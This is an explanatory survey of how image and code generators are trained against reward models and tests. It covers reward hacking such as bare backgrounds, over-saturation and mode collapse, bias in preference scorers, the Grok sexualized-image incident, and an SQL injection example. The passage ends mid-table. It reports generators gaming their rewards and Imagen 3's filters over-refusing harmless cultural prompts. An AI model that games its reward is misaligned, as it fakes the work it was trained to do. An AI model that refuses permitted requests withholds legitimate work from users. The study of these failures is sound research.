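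Adding ArtifactReward to the training improved the realism rating in every combination tested. For the larger model with HPS, realism rose from 0.47 to 0.66, while the aesthetic rating fell from 0.65 to 0.58, partly because the colours became less exaggerated. The accuracy of 0.80 may be somewhat too high, since the researchers don't describe a test set separate from the pictures they used to tune the question. ArtifactReward is also a learned score and makes mistakes, so very long training against it could plausibly favour the kinds of damage it misses.

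### Bare backgrounds

Image generators can hack even a verifiable reward, such as one from an object detector. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, when Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained only on GenEval, a benchmark that uses a detector to check counts, colours and positions, hacking appeared very early and was typically more severe than with taste scores. The images contained the requested objects, but their backgrounds became simple or disappeared.

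Suppose the prompt asks for four giraffes. The detector counts the giraffes it finds, which is only a small part of what the user wanted, even if the count is almost always right. It gives no credit for grass, trees or evening light, all of which can make a giraffe harder to find. A picture of four giraffes on a blank background is therefore more likely to get full marks than one with a savanna behind them. A taste score depends on the whole picture, so it would usually drop if the savanna disappeared.

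Detectors don't always fail first. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the HPS run began to collapse shortly after step 1,200, while they could follow the detector run for the full 3,000 steps. This may be because a detector's score has a maximum. Once all four giraffes are in the image, the score can't rise any further, whereas slightly stronger colours may always raise a taste score a little more.

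An obvious fix is to add a preference score to the accuracy reward. When Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval and HPS together, the model kept the right objects and put them in richer scenes. Hong and colleagues' combination of HPS and the detector also gave steadier, more moderate improvements, though the colours remained over-saturated. However, combining rewards slows progress on each one. After 300 rounds of training with GRPO, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.96 on GenEval when that was the only reward, but 0.77 when it shared the training equally with HPS and CLIP's text-match score. Each reward also got only a third of the prompts, so conflict between the rewards explains only part of the gap. Liang and colleagues' own method, which trains a critic with a separate output for each reward, had a smaller drop, from 0.98 to 0.92. Even with combined rewards, the models came to rely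 on the shortcuts after enough training.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, offer an explanation for why weighted sums of rewards remain hackable. The highest achievable score varies by prompt. A good picture of an empty white room may never score as high as a good picture of a carnival, but ordinary training pushes for a higher score on both. Once the picture of the room is about as good as it can get, most remaining ways to raise its score are shortcuts. The rewards can also conflict. After 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen 7.3% and the HPS score had fallen 2.8%.

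Their method therefore sets a separate target for each prompt. It generates many pictures for the prompt and keeps each one unless another is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. Training then moves the other pictures' scores towards those of the kept pictures. A vision-language model also checks for early signs of collapse, and if it finds any, it removes the reward responsible and returns training to an earlier checkpoint. People preferred the results nearly 80% of the time, but only 17% of the pictures beat the baseline on all four rewards at once. The method also needs many extra pictures per prompt and examples of each reward's collapse.

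### Does the KL penalty prevent hacking or delay it?

The standard restraint is the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the reference policy. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps with and without the penalty. They also measured HPSv3, a newer preference score that was not used in training, and how much the images for the same prompt varied.

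| | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

HPSv3 rises slightly with the penalty, but this may overstate how well the penalty works, because that model had only reached 0.81 on GenEval and so had done less of the optimizing that causes the hacking. When Liang and colleagues compared runs that had reached about the same reward, they found similar hacking with and without the penalty. They concluded that the penalty mainly changes how long the hacking takes to appear. They give no numbers for this, but the table is consistent with it.

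The penalty can also block real improvements. He et al. trained models to draw one to nine objects and then asked for ten, which the original model got right 1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 28% without a penalty but only to 9% with a fairly strong one, because the penalty kept the model close to a reference policy that could hardly do the task.

When the reward is a taste score, the penalty can lower it by much less. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that Flow-GRPO training on PickScore raised the score from 22.34 to 23.41 without the penalty and to 23.31 with it. It also reports that an adaptive version of the penalty, used with another training algorithm, kept rewards high and gave fewer blank white backgrounds. So Liang and colleagues' finding may not hold for every form of the penalty.

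GARDO (gated and adaptive regularization with diversity-aware optimization) is another attempt to improve it. The idea is to penalize only the pictures whose scores look suspicious. For each picture, it computes

suspicion = win rate under the training reward − average win rate under two other reward models

where the win rate is the share of the batch that the picture beats. A picture that beats 90% of the batch according to the detector but only 30% according to the other two has a suspicion of 0.6. Only the most suspicious pictures, around 10% of them, get the KL penalty. GARDO also replaces the reference policy with the current policy from time to time, so the model can keep moving. Finally, it gives more weight to good pictures that differ from the others in their group.

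GARDO's row in the table is better evidence than the ordinary penalty's, because GARDO matched the GenEval score of the model without a penalty and lost far less on HPSv3. It also got 38% of the ten-object pictures right. The diversity figure deserves less weight, since the training directly rewarded the kind of differences the test measures.

GARDO's weak point is its dependence on two other reward models, ImageReward and the Aesthetic Score. In Hong and colleagues' test, the Aesthetic Score gave damaged pictures higher scores than intact ones, so GARDO would probably miss many distorted objects, though it may catch blank backgrounds well. He and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the approach can scale to video generators, which need far more computing power.

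### Too bright or too dark

Different preference scores can push an image generator in opposite directions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Pref-GRPO* that training on HPS made pictures over-saturated, while training on UnifiedReward, a score from a vision-language model, made them unnaturally dark. People are unlikely to have wanted both, so these effects must come at least partly from quirks of the reward models.

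They blame a step in GRPO that divides each picture's lead over the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four similar pictures score 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 and 0.304. The differences are tiny and may be meaningless, but dividing by a similarly tiny standard deviation gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would give the same advantages. The researchers call this an "illusory advantage", because the model gets an equally strong push whether the best picture is much better or hardly better.

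Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with pairwise comparisons. A separate model picks the better picture in each pair, and each picture's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. People find it easier to choose between two similar pictures than to give each a well-calibrated score. The paper reports less reward hacking and a gain of 5.84% on its own benchmark of how well pictures match their prompts.

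Yet the explanation doesn't quite fit the remedy. If the comparison model ranks the four pictures consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Pref-GRPO also divides these by their standard deviation, and the advantages again come out as −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so tiny differences between pictures still produce equally large advantages. The improvement more likely comes from a better ranking, in which fewer pictures win merely because they share a quirk the scorer likes.

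He and colleagues tried the more direct fix of leaving out the division, which helped only slightly. In the GenEval runs without a KL penalty, HPSv3 was 6.73 with the division and 6.91 without it, compared with 9.70 for the original model. The reward in those runs came from a detector, though, so they don't properly test a theory about closely bunched taste scores. He and colleagues also object that Pref-GRPO takes a lot of compute and works only for preference rewards. For a group of 24 pictures, a scorer runs 24 times, but Pref-GRPO has 276 pairs to compare.

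### Every picture in the same style

A model can also lose variety even though each picture still looks fine on its own. Chen, Hu and colleagues call this preference mode collapse in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025). After training on HPS, the FLUX image generator produced nearly identical faces for prompts that asked for different people. It also ignored requests for black-and-white pictures and used its usual look.

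DivGenBench measures this with 3,200 prompts, split equally among those that vary the person, the artistic style, the layout and the photographic tone. Because the prompts explicitly request these differences, the benchmark tests whether a model can still produce variety when asked, not how much its images vary without such requests. The measurements combine simple image statistics with networks that recognize faces, locate objects and compare styles. In this table, higher is better for every measure except the sameness of faces, where lower is better.

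| | HPS | Sameness of faces | Style coverage | Layout spread | Tonal variety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original FLUX | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| Flow-GRPO on HPS | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO on HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| D²-Align on HPS | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Training on the Human Preference Score (HPS) alone cut style coverage by three quarters. Adding CLIP's text-match score recovered much of the variety, but HPS rose less.

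D²-Align, the researchers' own method, tries to correct the reward model instead. The researchers found that HPS gave a high score to an oily, over-rendered picture for a prompt that asked for minimalism. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt that HPS received lowered the score of such pictures. D²-Align learns a small shift in the numerical representation of the prompt, instead of searching for the best word, while the image generator stays fixed. It then trains the generator on the shifted score. D²-Align reached the same HPS score as the combination with CLIP, and its images were more varied on all four measures. The extra stage took about 2,000 steps before the correction became reliable. Because the shift compensates for the biases of one reward model, a different reward model would presumably need a new shift.

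### Unrequested people and anime

Some newer reward models score the compressed, partly noisy image inside a diffusion model without decoding it into pixels. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built one from Stable Diffusion 3.5 that roughly halved the peak memory needed for training, compared with HPSv3. Its score initially rose together with PickScore, which they didn't use for training, but PickScore later levelled off or fell. By step 780, the generator sometimes added human figures to scenes that didn't call for any, and it drifted towards an anime style whenever the prompt didn't ask for realism.

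A single anime picture is a good answer to a prompt that doesn't mention style. Overuse of the style is visible only across many pictures, so a scorer that looks at one picture at a time is poorly suited to detecting it. The researchers did notice that their reward model scored pictures with people in them higher. They found that a KL penalty and tighter limits on each update delayed these tendencies, which agrees with Liang and colleagues' account of the penalty.

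Developers can often only delay reward hacking, so they also stop training early. *PAST* (2026), a paper on more efficient sampling from diffusion models, still describes reward hacking as unresolved, and Liang and colleagues recommend early stopping even when several rewards are in use. Early stopping is easy to implement, but developers have to know when to stop. A score not used in training, such as PickScore, can help, unless it shares the training reward's biases. Ba and colleagues add that the first signs are slight and that a model is hard to recover once the damage is obvious.

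Stopping training early also gives up whatever the model was still learning. When He and colleagues used GARDO to train a model to write text in pictures, continuing from 600 to 1,400 steps raised the accuracy of the lettering from 92% to 96%, but the HPSv3 score fell from 9.75, just above the original model's, to 9.51, just below it. Someone who mainly needs accurate lettering, for shop signs for example, might well prefer the later version.

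## Whose taste does an image generator learn, and what counts as harm in a picture?

An image generator can override a user's request even when its reward model predicts the average rater perfectly. Suppose a user asks for a bleak, badly lit, out-of-focus photograph of a birthday party, but nine raters in ten prefer a sharp and cheerful one, whatever the prompt says. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that predicts this exactly must score the cheerful picture higher by log 9, or about 2.2 points. If the generator used to make both pictures equally often, the best policy with β at 0.5 makes the cheerful one exp(2.2/0.5) ≈ 81 times as often, so a 90% majority among raters becomes almost 99% of the output.

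*Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether existing reward models behave like this. A language model rewrote each of 300 ordinary captions to ask for qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting, blurred detail or a gloomy mood. Ten image generators made one picture from each ordinary caption and one from its rewrite. A large vision-language model, whose verdicts agreed closely with people's, judged which of the two pictures better fitted the rewritten caption. The table shows how often various scorers agreed with that model.

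| Scorer | Agreement with the judge |
| --- | --- |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| BLIP | 96.5% |

HPSv3 did worse than a coin flip. CLIP and BLIP only measure how well an image matches a text, and every preference scorer in the table except HPSv3 started from one of these two kinds of network. So the captions weren't too hard to understand, and preference training made those scorers worse at this task. The instructions to raters may partly explain HPSv3's result, since *HPSv3* told them to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics as well as the match between text and image.

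The result was similar for real photographs. For 2,928 photographs with apparently deliberate blur, grain or extreme exposure, Guo and colleagues generated a clean picture of the same content. HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, although the prompt asked for the photograph's style. They also note that Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scores only 5.23, while polished AI images often score 10 to 15. That comparison is weaker, because Bradley-Terry training only fixes the gaps between scores of pictures for the same prompt.

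The effect on generators varies. In about 64% of cases, a version of FLUX trained with DanceGRPO on HPSv2.1 and CLIP produced a picture from the rewritten caption that fitted that caption no better than the ordinary picture did. It also drew happy faces reliably but often failed at angry, fearful or sad ones. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore made its pictures more polished but didn't significantly lower its success rate. Google's Nano Banana followed both kinds of caption well, so a generator can make attractive pictures without losing the ability to make ugly ones.

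Most people presumably want attractive pictures, and Guo and colleagues accept that as a reasonable default. They object when the default overrides an explicit request. They also argue that users will adapt to the model's taste, which they call "reversed alignment", but they didn't measure whether this happens.

One practical response is to score how well an image follows the prompt separately from how much people like it. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines a human-preference score with one score for the presence of requested content and another for the absence of unwanted additions. A large enough gain in visual appeal could still outweigh a missed request.

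### Who the raters are

An average also depends on whose choices go into it. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traces the ratings behind the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which developers have used both to select training images for Stable Diffusion and to evaluate generated ones. About 60% of the predictor's own training images came from an English-language photography competition site. Most of the rest came from a project where 294 AI enthusiasts rated generated images, and the 50 most active people supplied 87% of those ratings. Another 18 volunteers rated images of logos. The founder of LAION, the non-profit that released the predictor, gave the three sources equal weight because the results suited his "subjective taste".

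The researchers ran the predictor on 249,351 images from New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, a common cut-off for high quality, and these included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. No Islamic or Egyptian work reached the cut-off, nor did any from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. But no Greek, Roman or medieval European work did either, so some of the apparent cultural bias is probably a preference for flat, realistic pictures over objects. The predictor also gave only one of 762 works by Picasso a score of 6.5 or more, compared with 208 of 214 by Édouard Cortès, a painter of Paris street scenes.

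Later projects documented their raters better. The annotators for *Human Preference Score v2* were ordinary people with no special expertise. Of the HPSv3 annotators, 56% were women and 89% were between 18 and 40. Each had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs before starting. The developers then trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' choice exceeded 95%. Average agreement rose from 59.9% in the older dataset to 76.5% in the new one. Strict selection removes careless clicks, but as Guo and colleagues note, it also removes the pairs on which people really disagree, where unconventional taste would show up.

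The Arena leaderboard, where members of the public vote for one of two models' pictures, draws on a much wider group. The 2026 post-training project used about five million of its votes, cast from April 2025 to June 2026. More votes make the estimate of average taste more precise, but people with unusual taste are still outvoted.

### Attractive faces, White faces

Raters can also let a quality they weren't asked to judge affect their choices. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, showed 47 people sets of four faces, two of them real photographs, and told them that AI had generated all four. People tended to rank the real face they found more attractive above the other real one, even when asked to judge only image quality. The bias was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

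The same bias appears in reward models. When the researchers edited 40 facial attributes one at a time, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores of four of the five preference models they tested, including PickScore (0.64) and HPSv2.1 (0.68). The correlation was weakest for ImageReward (0.30), whose annotators had instructions about fidelity and the match to the prompt.

They also used ReNO, which raises a score by adjusting the starting noise and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", they ran 20 steps to raise the preference score HPSv2.1. The average attractiveness of one generator's faces, as estimated by a separate network on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. Ordinary fine-tuning on preference scores made faces more attractive too, and made them younger and more often female.

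Their correction is simple:

adjusted score = score + b · attractiveness + c

The researchers choose b and c to make the adjusted score as uninformative as possible about attractiveness while changing the score as little as possible. For HPSv3 and pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09. This kind of correction only removes biases that someone has already thought to measure. The researchers also didn't train a generator on the adjusted scores.

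Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used ReNO to look for sexual and racial bias. Raising PickScore increased the share of pictures that a classifier marked as not safe for work by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, though the prompts were ordinary, such as a person holding a cellphone. In another test, they started from pictures of doctors and other workers of different races, with prompts that didn't mention race. According to an automatic classifier, optimizing for HPS turned 89% of the non-White subjects White, and optimizing for ImageReward turned 76% White.

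CLIP, which had no preference training, did the same to 36%, so the raters can't be responsible for the whole effect. The exact percentages are uncertain because the classifier was also built on CLIP. Adjusting the noise for one picture also differs from training a generator, although both push images toward higher scores.

### Cultural knowledge

A picture can be attractive and still look wrong to the people whose lives it shows. For *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025), raters from ten countries judged pictures of greetings, meals, religious practices and festivals in their own country. A Hindu wedding, for example, should include a sacred fire even if the prompt doesn't mention one. Raters gave pictures less than full marks for matching the prompt 44% of the time. The best automatic scorer's ratings of this match correlated with theirs at 0.31, fairly close to the 0.38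 between two human raters. The scorer HPSv2 did relatively poorly, which the researchers attribute to a lack of diversity in its annotators and prompts.

The raters' overall scores depended more on how well the image matched the prompt than on image quality, but in side-by-side comparisons quality often matters more. So the usual way of collecting preferences, asking which of two pictures someone likes better, may itself favour looks over accuracy.

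In *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, Chang and Chen (2026) trained a reward model on pairs from this benchmark, with a fixed instruction to consider customs such as dining etiquette and religious practice. It chose the culturally preferred picture 83.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for PickScore and 76.8% for VQAScore, a general scorer that questions a vision-language model about the picture. The test somewhat favoured the new model, because the model had learned from similar pairs and the researchers had removed the pairs that were closest to a tie. They haven't used the model to train an image generator.

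### A reward model for each person

A more direct answer to differences in taste is to give each user their own score. *Personalize at Test Time* does this by reweighting existing scores:

user's score = λ₁ · score₁ + λ₂ · score₂ + …

A few comparisons from the user are enough to estimate the weights. One person might have a high weight on matching the prompt and another on aesthetics. For 631 Pick-a-Pic users, the personal weights predicted choices better than any single score did. But reweighting can't capture a taste that none of the original scores measures.

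*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) instead learns a numerical profile for each user. It builds a new user's profile from 15 rated images by blending the profiles of five people in the training data. It predicted both individual and average ratings better than HPSv3. The advantage on individual ratings is unsurprising, since HPSv3 gives an image the same score for every user, but the advantage on average ratings suggests that personalization needn't make a model worse at predicting shared taste. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) has a language model write down what a user seems to care about, based on past choices, and then judges new pictures by those criteria.

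None of this fully solves the birthday-party case. Someone who wants a bleak book cover today may want a cheerful invitation tomorrow. A profile built from past choices mostly captures what they usually like, so the prompt is a better guide to what they want now.

### Who a picture can harm

When an image generator gets taste wrong, it is mainly the user who loses out, but harm often falls on someone else. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* gives hate symbols, gore and sexual content as examples of unsafe output, which mostly harm the viewer. A sexual image made without consent harms the person it depicts, even if that person never sees it and the user is happy with it. Imitations can take work away from an artist. A fake photograph of a crime or a battle can mislead the public even if it contains nothing shocking.

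Aesthetic scores don't measure any of these harms. The LAION predictor receives only the image, so a picture gets the same score whether or not the person in it consented, the artist gave permission, or someone posts it as news rather than fiction. Gore is visible in the image, but the predictor learned how much people liked images, not whether the images would distress anyone. Scores that also take the prompt into account are still computed without information about consent, permission or later use.

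Optimizing for looks can add to the harm, as with PickScore's effect on pictures of women. Greater realism also makes false evidence more convincing. Taylor and colleagues found that choosing training images by aesthetic score favoured images from websites where independent artists and photographers share or sell their work. Generators trained on such images learn disproportionately from people whose work they may replace.

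### Safe and unsafe pairs

Developers can use preference optimization against some of these harms through safety preference training, which treats the safe picture in each pair as the winner and the unsafe one as the loser. *AlignGuard* (2024) used a language model to write prompts for many unsafe concepts, along with a safe version of each prompt that stayed as close in meaning as possible. It then trained the generator on pairs of pictures made from these prompts, using the Diffusion-DPO loss.

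The close match within each pair is important because if every unsafe picture showed a dark bedroom and every safe one a sunny park, the model could learn to avoid dark bedrooms. A falling Diffusion-DPO loss doesn't guarantee better pictures, so developers also have to check the quality of pictures generated for harmless prompts.

An early experiment, *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (2023), used prompts such as "provocative art" that could produce either safe or unsafe images. One person labelled 1,000 images in each of ten rounds, and another checked the labels. By the end, the model consistently produced safe images. The researchers used so few people because they expected little disagreement about safety. People may agree about explicit nudity, but Guo and colleagues report that some earlier safety research labelled images as violence or self-harm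 merely because they showed negative emotions. Training on such labels would repeat the bias against bleak pictures.

*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) adapts the Diffusion-DPO loss to individual users' safety preferences. This makes sense for harm to the viewer, since adults differ in what they are willing to see, but not for harm to a person in the picture, because the user can't consent on that person's behalf.

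Concept removal also changes the generator's weights, but it doesn't need pairs of pictures. A common version trains the model so that its noise prediction for a prompt with an unwanted concept, such as nudity, matches its prediction without the concept. Safety pairs, unlike concept removal, show the model what to draw instead. Both methods stay in place when someone downloads an open model and switches off its filters, although further training can undo them. Both can also affect harmless pictures, because the same weights produce harmless and harmful ones.

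Prompt refusal and output filters don't change the model's weights, so they don't reduce the quality of the pictures they let through, but they can block harmless ones. When Nayak and colleagues sent Google's Imagen 3 their 983 prompts about everyday customs, such as family meals and festivals, its safety filters blocked 290 (29.5%), mainly because of policies against depicting children. OpenAI's GPT-Image blocked only five. Given the subjects of the prompts, nearly all of Imagen 3's refusals were probably unnecessary.

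However, these outer layers can use information that isn't in the finished picture. An output filter may rate a swimsuit picture of an invented person and one of a real classmate as equally harmless. But if the user uploaded the classmate's photo and asked the service to remove her clothes, the request is reason enough to refuse.

### The Grok incident

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, often didn't refuse to make sexualized images. Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that a new feature let users alter pictures on the social network X, and that people used it on a mass scale to undress women and children in them. The research group AI Forensics examined 20,000 images that Grok generated between December 25, 2025 and January 1, 2026, and found that around half showed people in minimal attire, most of them women (*AI-Generated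 Image Abuse*, 2026). The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, gives a total of around three million sexualized images between December 29 and January 9, including 23,000 that probably showed minors.

On January 3, Fatimah quoted a post from Grok's account admitting to "lapses in safeguards". By January 13–14, the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% on X. That measure covers clothing rather than consent, but such a large drop suggests that new safeguards had some effect. However, AI Forensics reported in *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) that Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit material, including full nudity and sexual acts.

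The difference between X and the other two channels suggests that the main failure was in the checks on requests and outputs. xAI evidently hadn't removed its image generators' ability to make these pictures, so only those checks could block them, and xAI applied them late and unevenly. A better model of users' taste wouldn't have helped, since many users were getting the pictures they had asked for. In early February, the OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) recorded that Reuters journalists could still get sexualized images of people who hadn't consented.

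## How is a code generator trained, and what do passing tests leave out?

A computer can run a program and check its output, so developers of code generators don't have to ask people which of two programs works. They mostly rely on unit tests, which are short pieces of code that call a function with a known input and compare its output with the correct one. A test for a sorting function might give it 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3.

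### Turning test results into a reward

In the basic training loop, the model reads a problem and writes a program, and a sandbox runs the program against the tests. (A sandbox is an isolated environment where faulty code can't damage anything important.) The results become the reward, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring programs more likely. The most obvious reward is a share:

reward = tests passed / total tests

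Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, an early system of this kind, used a coarser scale:

| Outcome | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| The program doesn't compile | −1.0 |
| It compiles but crashes | −0.6 |
| It runs but fails at least one test | −0.3 |
| It passes every test | +1.0 |

Under an all-or-nothing reward, a program that fails one test out of ten gets the same reward as one that fails all ten. Rewarding the share of tests passed gives them 0.9 and 0. But this partial credit can mislead. Suppose a function should report whether a number is prime, and seven of its ten test inputs aren't. A program that always answers "not prime" then gets 0.7. Partial credit also helps little with very hard problems. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) points out that when most programs fail every test, the model can't learn the difference between nearly correct code and nonsense.

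A single wrong line can make a whole program fail, and the reward doesn't show which line it was. Le and colleagues trained a second model, a critic, to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have, and used its internal estimates to weight each token separately in training. Their model set a record on APPS, a collection of programming problems, by solving just over 2% of them with one attempt each and just over 20% with a thousand.

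*SWE-MILE* (2026) traces how training has since moved from single functions to whole repositories, meaning all the files of a software project. SWE-Gym turned real bug reports from GitHub into training tasks with runnable tests, and R2E-Gym generated tasks and tests automatically. SWE-smith inserted bugs into real projects to make tens of thousands of tasks, and DeNovoSWE has the model write an entire repository from a description. The usual benchmark is SWE-bench, where the model gets a real bug report and has to change the project's code. According to *SERA* (2026), a change solves the task if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed.

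The model does this work as an agent, issuing commands and reading their output until it submits its change. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training on about 280 SWE-bench tasks with a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't, so the model gets only one reward for a long series of commands. Running all these projects is also cumbersome, so *SWE-World* (2026) trains a model to predict whether the tests would pass. This replaces the verifiable reward with a learned one, which can be wrong in the ways learned rewards usually are. The final evaluation still uses the real tests.

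### Preference pairs without human raters

Test results can also supply the pairs for DPO. In *PLUM*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write tests and a solution for each programming task. They kept the tests only if the solution passed them, which happened for 42% to 64% of the sets, depending on the source of the tasks. The model in training then wrote at least 20 programs per task. The researchers discarded programs that didn't run. Of the rest, those that passed every test became the chosen examples and those that failed any test became the rejected ones.

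DPO on these pairs raised the share of problems that DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct solved on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python tasks, from 75.4% to 80.5%. Training it to imitate only the successful programs lowered the share slightly, to 74.4%. So training on comparisons can work better than imitation for teaching a model to write programs, although Askell and colleagues found little such advantage for teaching it to judge them. However, DPO lowered another model's HumanEval score from 72.6% to 71.3%.

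CodeDPO, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), doesn't need a stronger model to write the tests. One model writes 15 programs and a set of tests for each task, and the programs and tests then score each other. Everything starts with a score of 1, and each round updates a program's score as follows:

new score = (1 − d) · old score + d · (sum of the scores of the tests it passes)

A test's score changes in the same way, using the scores of the programs that pass it. Suppose programs A and B pass only tests 1 and 2, and program C passes only tests 3 and 4. Each program passes two tests, so after one round with d = 0.5 all three programs score 1.5. Tests 1 and 2 also score 1.5 because two programs pass them, while tests 3 and 4 stay at 1, so after the second round A and B score 2.25 and C scores 1.75.

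The method rewards agreement between programs and tests, which usually goes with correctness. But if most of the programs and tests misread the task in the same way, it will rank the one correct program below the wrong ones. With d at 0.85 and ten rounds, the researchers built 93,000 pairs for correctness and another 21,000 for speed, for about $80. Training on these pairs raised the standard benchmark scores of every model they tried. *Code-Optimise* (2024) also combined passed-versus-failed pairs with quick-versus-slow ones, and its best models wrote much shorter code, up to 48% shorter on one benchmark.

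### What programmers choose

Programmers don't choose code by its test results alone. For *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an extension for a popular code editor that shows two suggestions from different models and counts accepting one as a vote. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The resulting ranking barely correlated with the rankings on three test-based benchmarks (rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.10, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). It correlated much better (0.62) with the ranking from votes on coding questions in Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots' answers.

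With only ten models, one or two changes in rank can shift such a correlation a lot. The tasks also differed, since benchmark problems are mostly self-contained and these programmers were mostly filling gaps in their own code. The votes are also an imperfect measure, because the median user chose after seven seconds, which is enough time to see whether a suggestion fits but hardly enough to find a subtle bug.

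Letting people run the code helps with this. In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) let website visitors try out and edit both programs before voting. The code for two web pages may look equally plausible, but running it can show that only one has a working photo gallery. From more than 14,000 conversations, the researchers kept about 4,700 votes from users who had run the code. Most language models also predicted people's votes better when given the results of running the programs.

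To find out what tests miss, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-IF*, added style and design instructions to ordinary coding tasks. They wrote 30 instructions that a program can check, such as a maximum line length or a required format for documentation. They then compared 31 models' scores with ratings based on more than 800,000 public votes. A mixture of test results and instruction-following matched the ratings best, with 40% to 70% of the weight on instruction-following for everyday programming tasks, depending on the type of correlation. The best mixture can't do worse than either score alone, because the researchers chose the weight after seeing the ratings, but they report a clear margin. Following instructions predicted the ratings better than passing tests did for everyday tasks, but worse for competition problems.

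So test scores and human choices agree only partly, and the agreement depends on the task. Neither is a good measure of security.

### One query, two functions

Suppose a web shop needs a function that looks up a customer's orders by email address. A model writes two versions:

```
def orders_a(db, email):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()

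def orders_b(db, email):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (email,)).fetchall()
```

One test looks up a customer with two orders, and another looks up an address that isn't in the database. Both functions pass both tests. For an ordinary address, they send the database effectively the same query.

The difference appears when someone types `x' OR '1'='1` into the email field. Version A pastes this into the query, which then selects every order where the email is x or 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the visitor gets every customer's orders. This is an SQL injection, one of the oldest and best-known attacks on websites. Version B sends the text separately from the query, so the database searches for a customer whose email address is that exact text and finds none.

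Reinforcement learning from these tests gives both versions the same reward. PLUM would put both among the chosen programs, and CodeDPO discards pairs whose scores are too close, though its speed comparison might rank version A higher if it ran slightly faster. People who tried both functions with ordinary addresses would see the same orders. But a human reviewer who knows about injection would choose version B, and a static analyser, a program that searches code for dangerous patterns without running it, would flag version A.

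A better test could also have separated them, but somebody has to think of it. For example, the ordinary address o'brien@example.com contains an apostrophe, which breaks version A's query.

The obvious fix is to add the analyser's result to the reward, as *SecureCodeRL* does:

reward = 0.6 · (share of tests passed) + 0.4 · (security score)

If the analyser gave version A a security score of 0.5, its total would be 0.8, against 1.0 for version B. However, a program that does nothing would get 0.4, because it contains no dangerous patterns. In the paper's pilot evaluation, the analyser found no problems in any program, so the security score added 0.4 to every reward and did not affect how the programs ranked.

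### Training for security

The two versions of the query differ in only a few tokens. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) argues that this makes ordinary preference optimization inefficient, because most of the tokens it trains on have nothing to do with security. The researchers had GPT-4o write about 10,000 pairs of insecure and secure programs. Analysers found problems in 37% of the supposedly secure versions, and in 13% after GPT-4o had revised them once. Their method, localized preference optimization (LPO), applies the preference only to the tokens that differ between the two programs and trains on the others by imitation. For StarCoder2, an open code model with seven billion parameters, the results were:

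| Training | Programs with a security problem | Problems solved on the first attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
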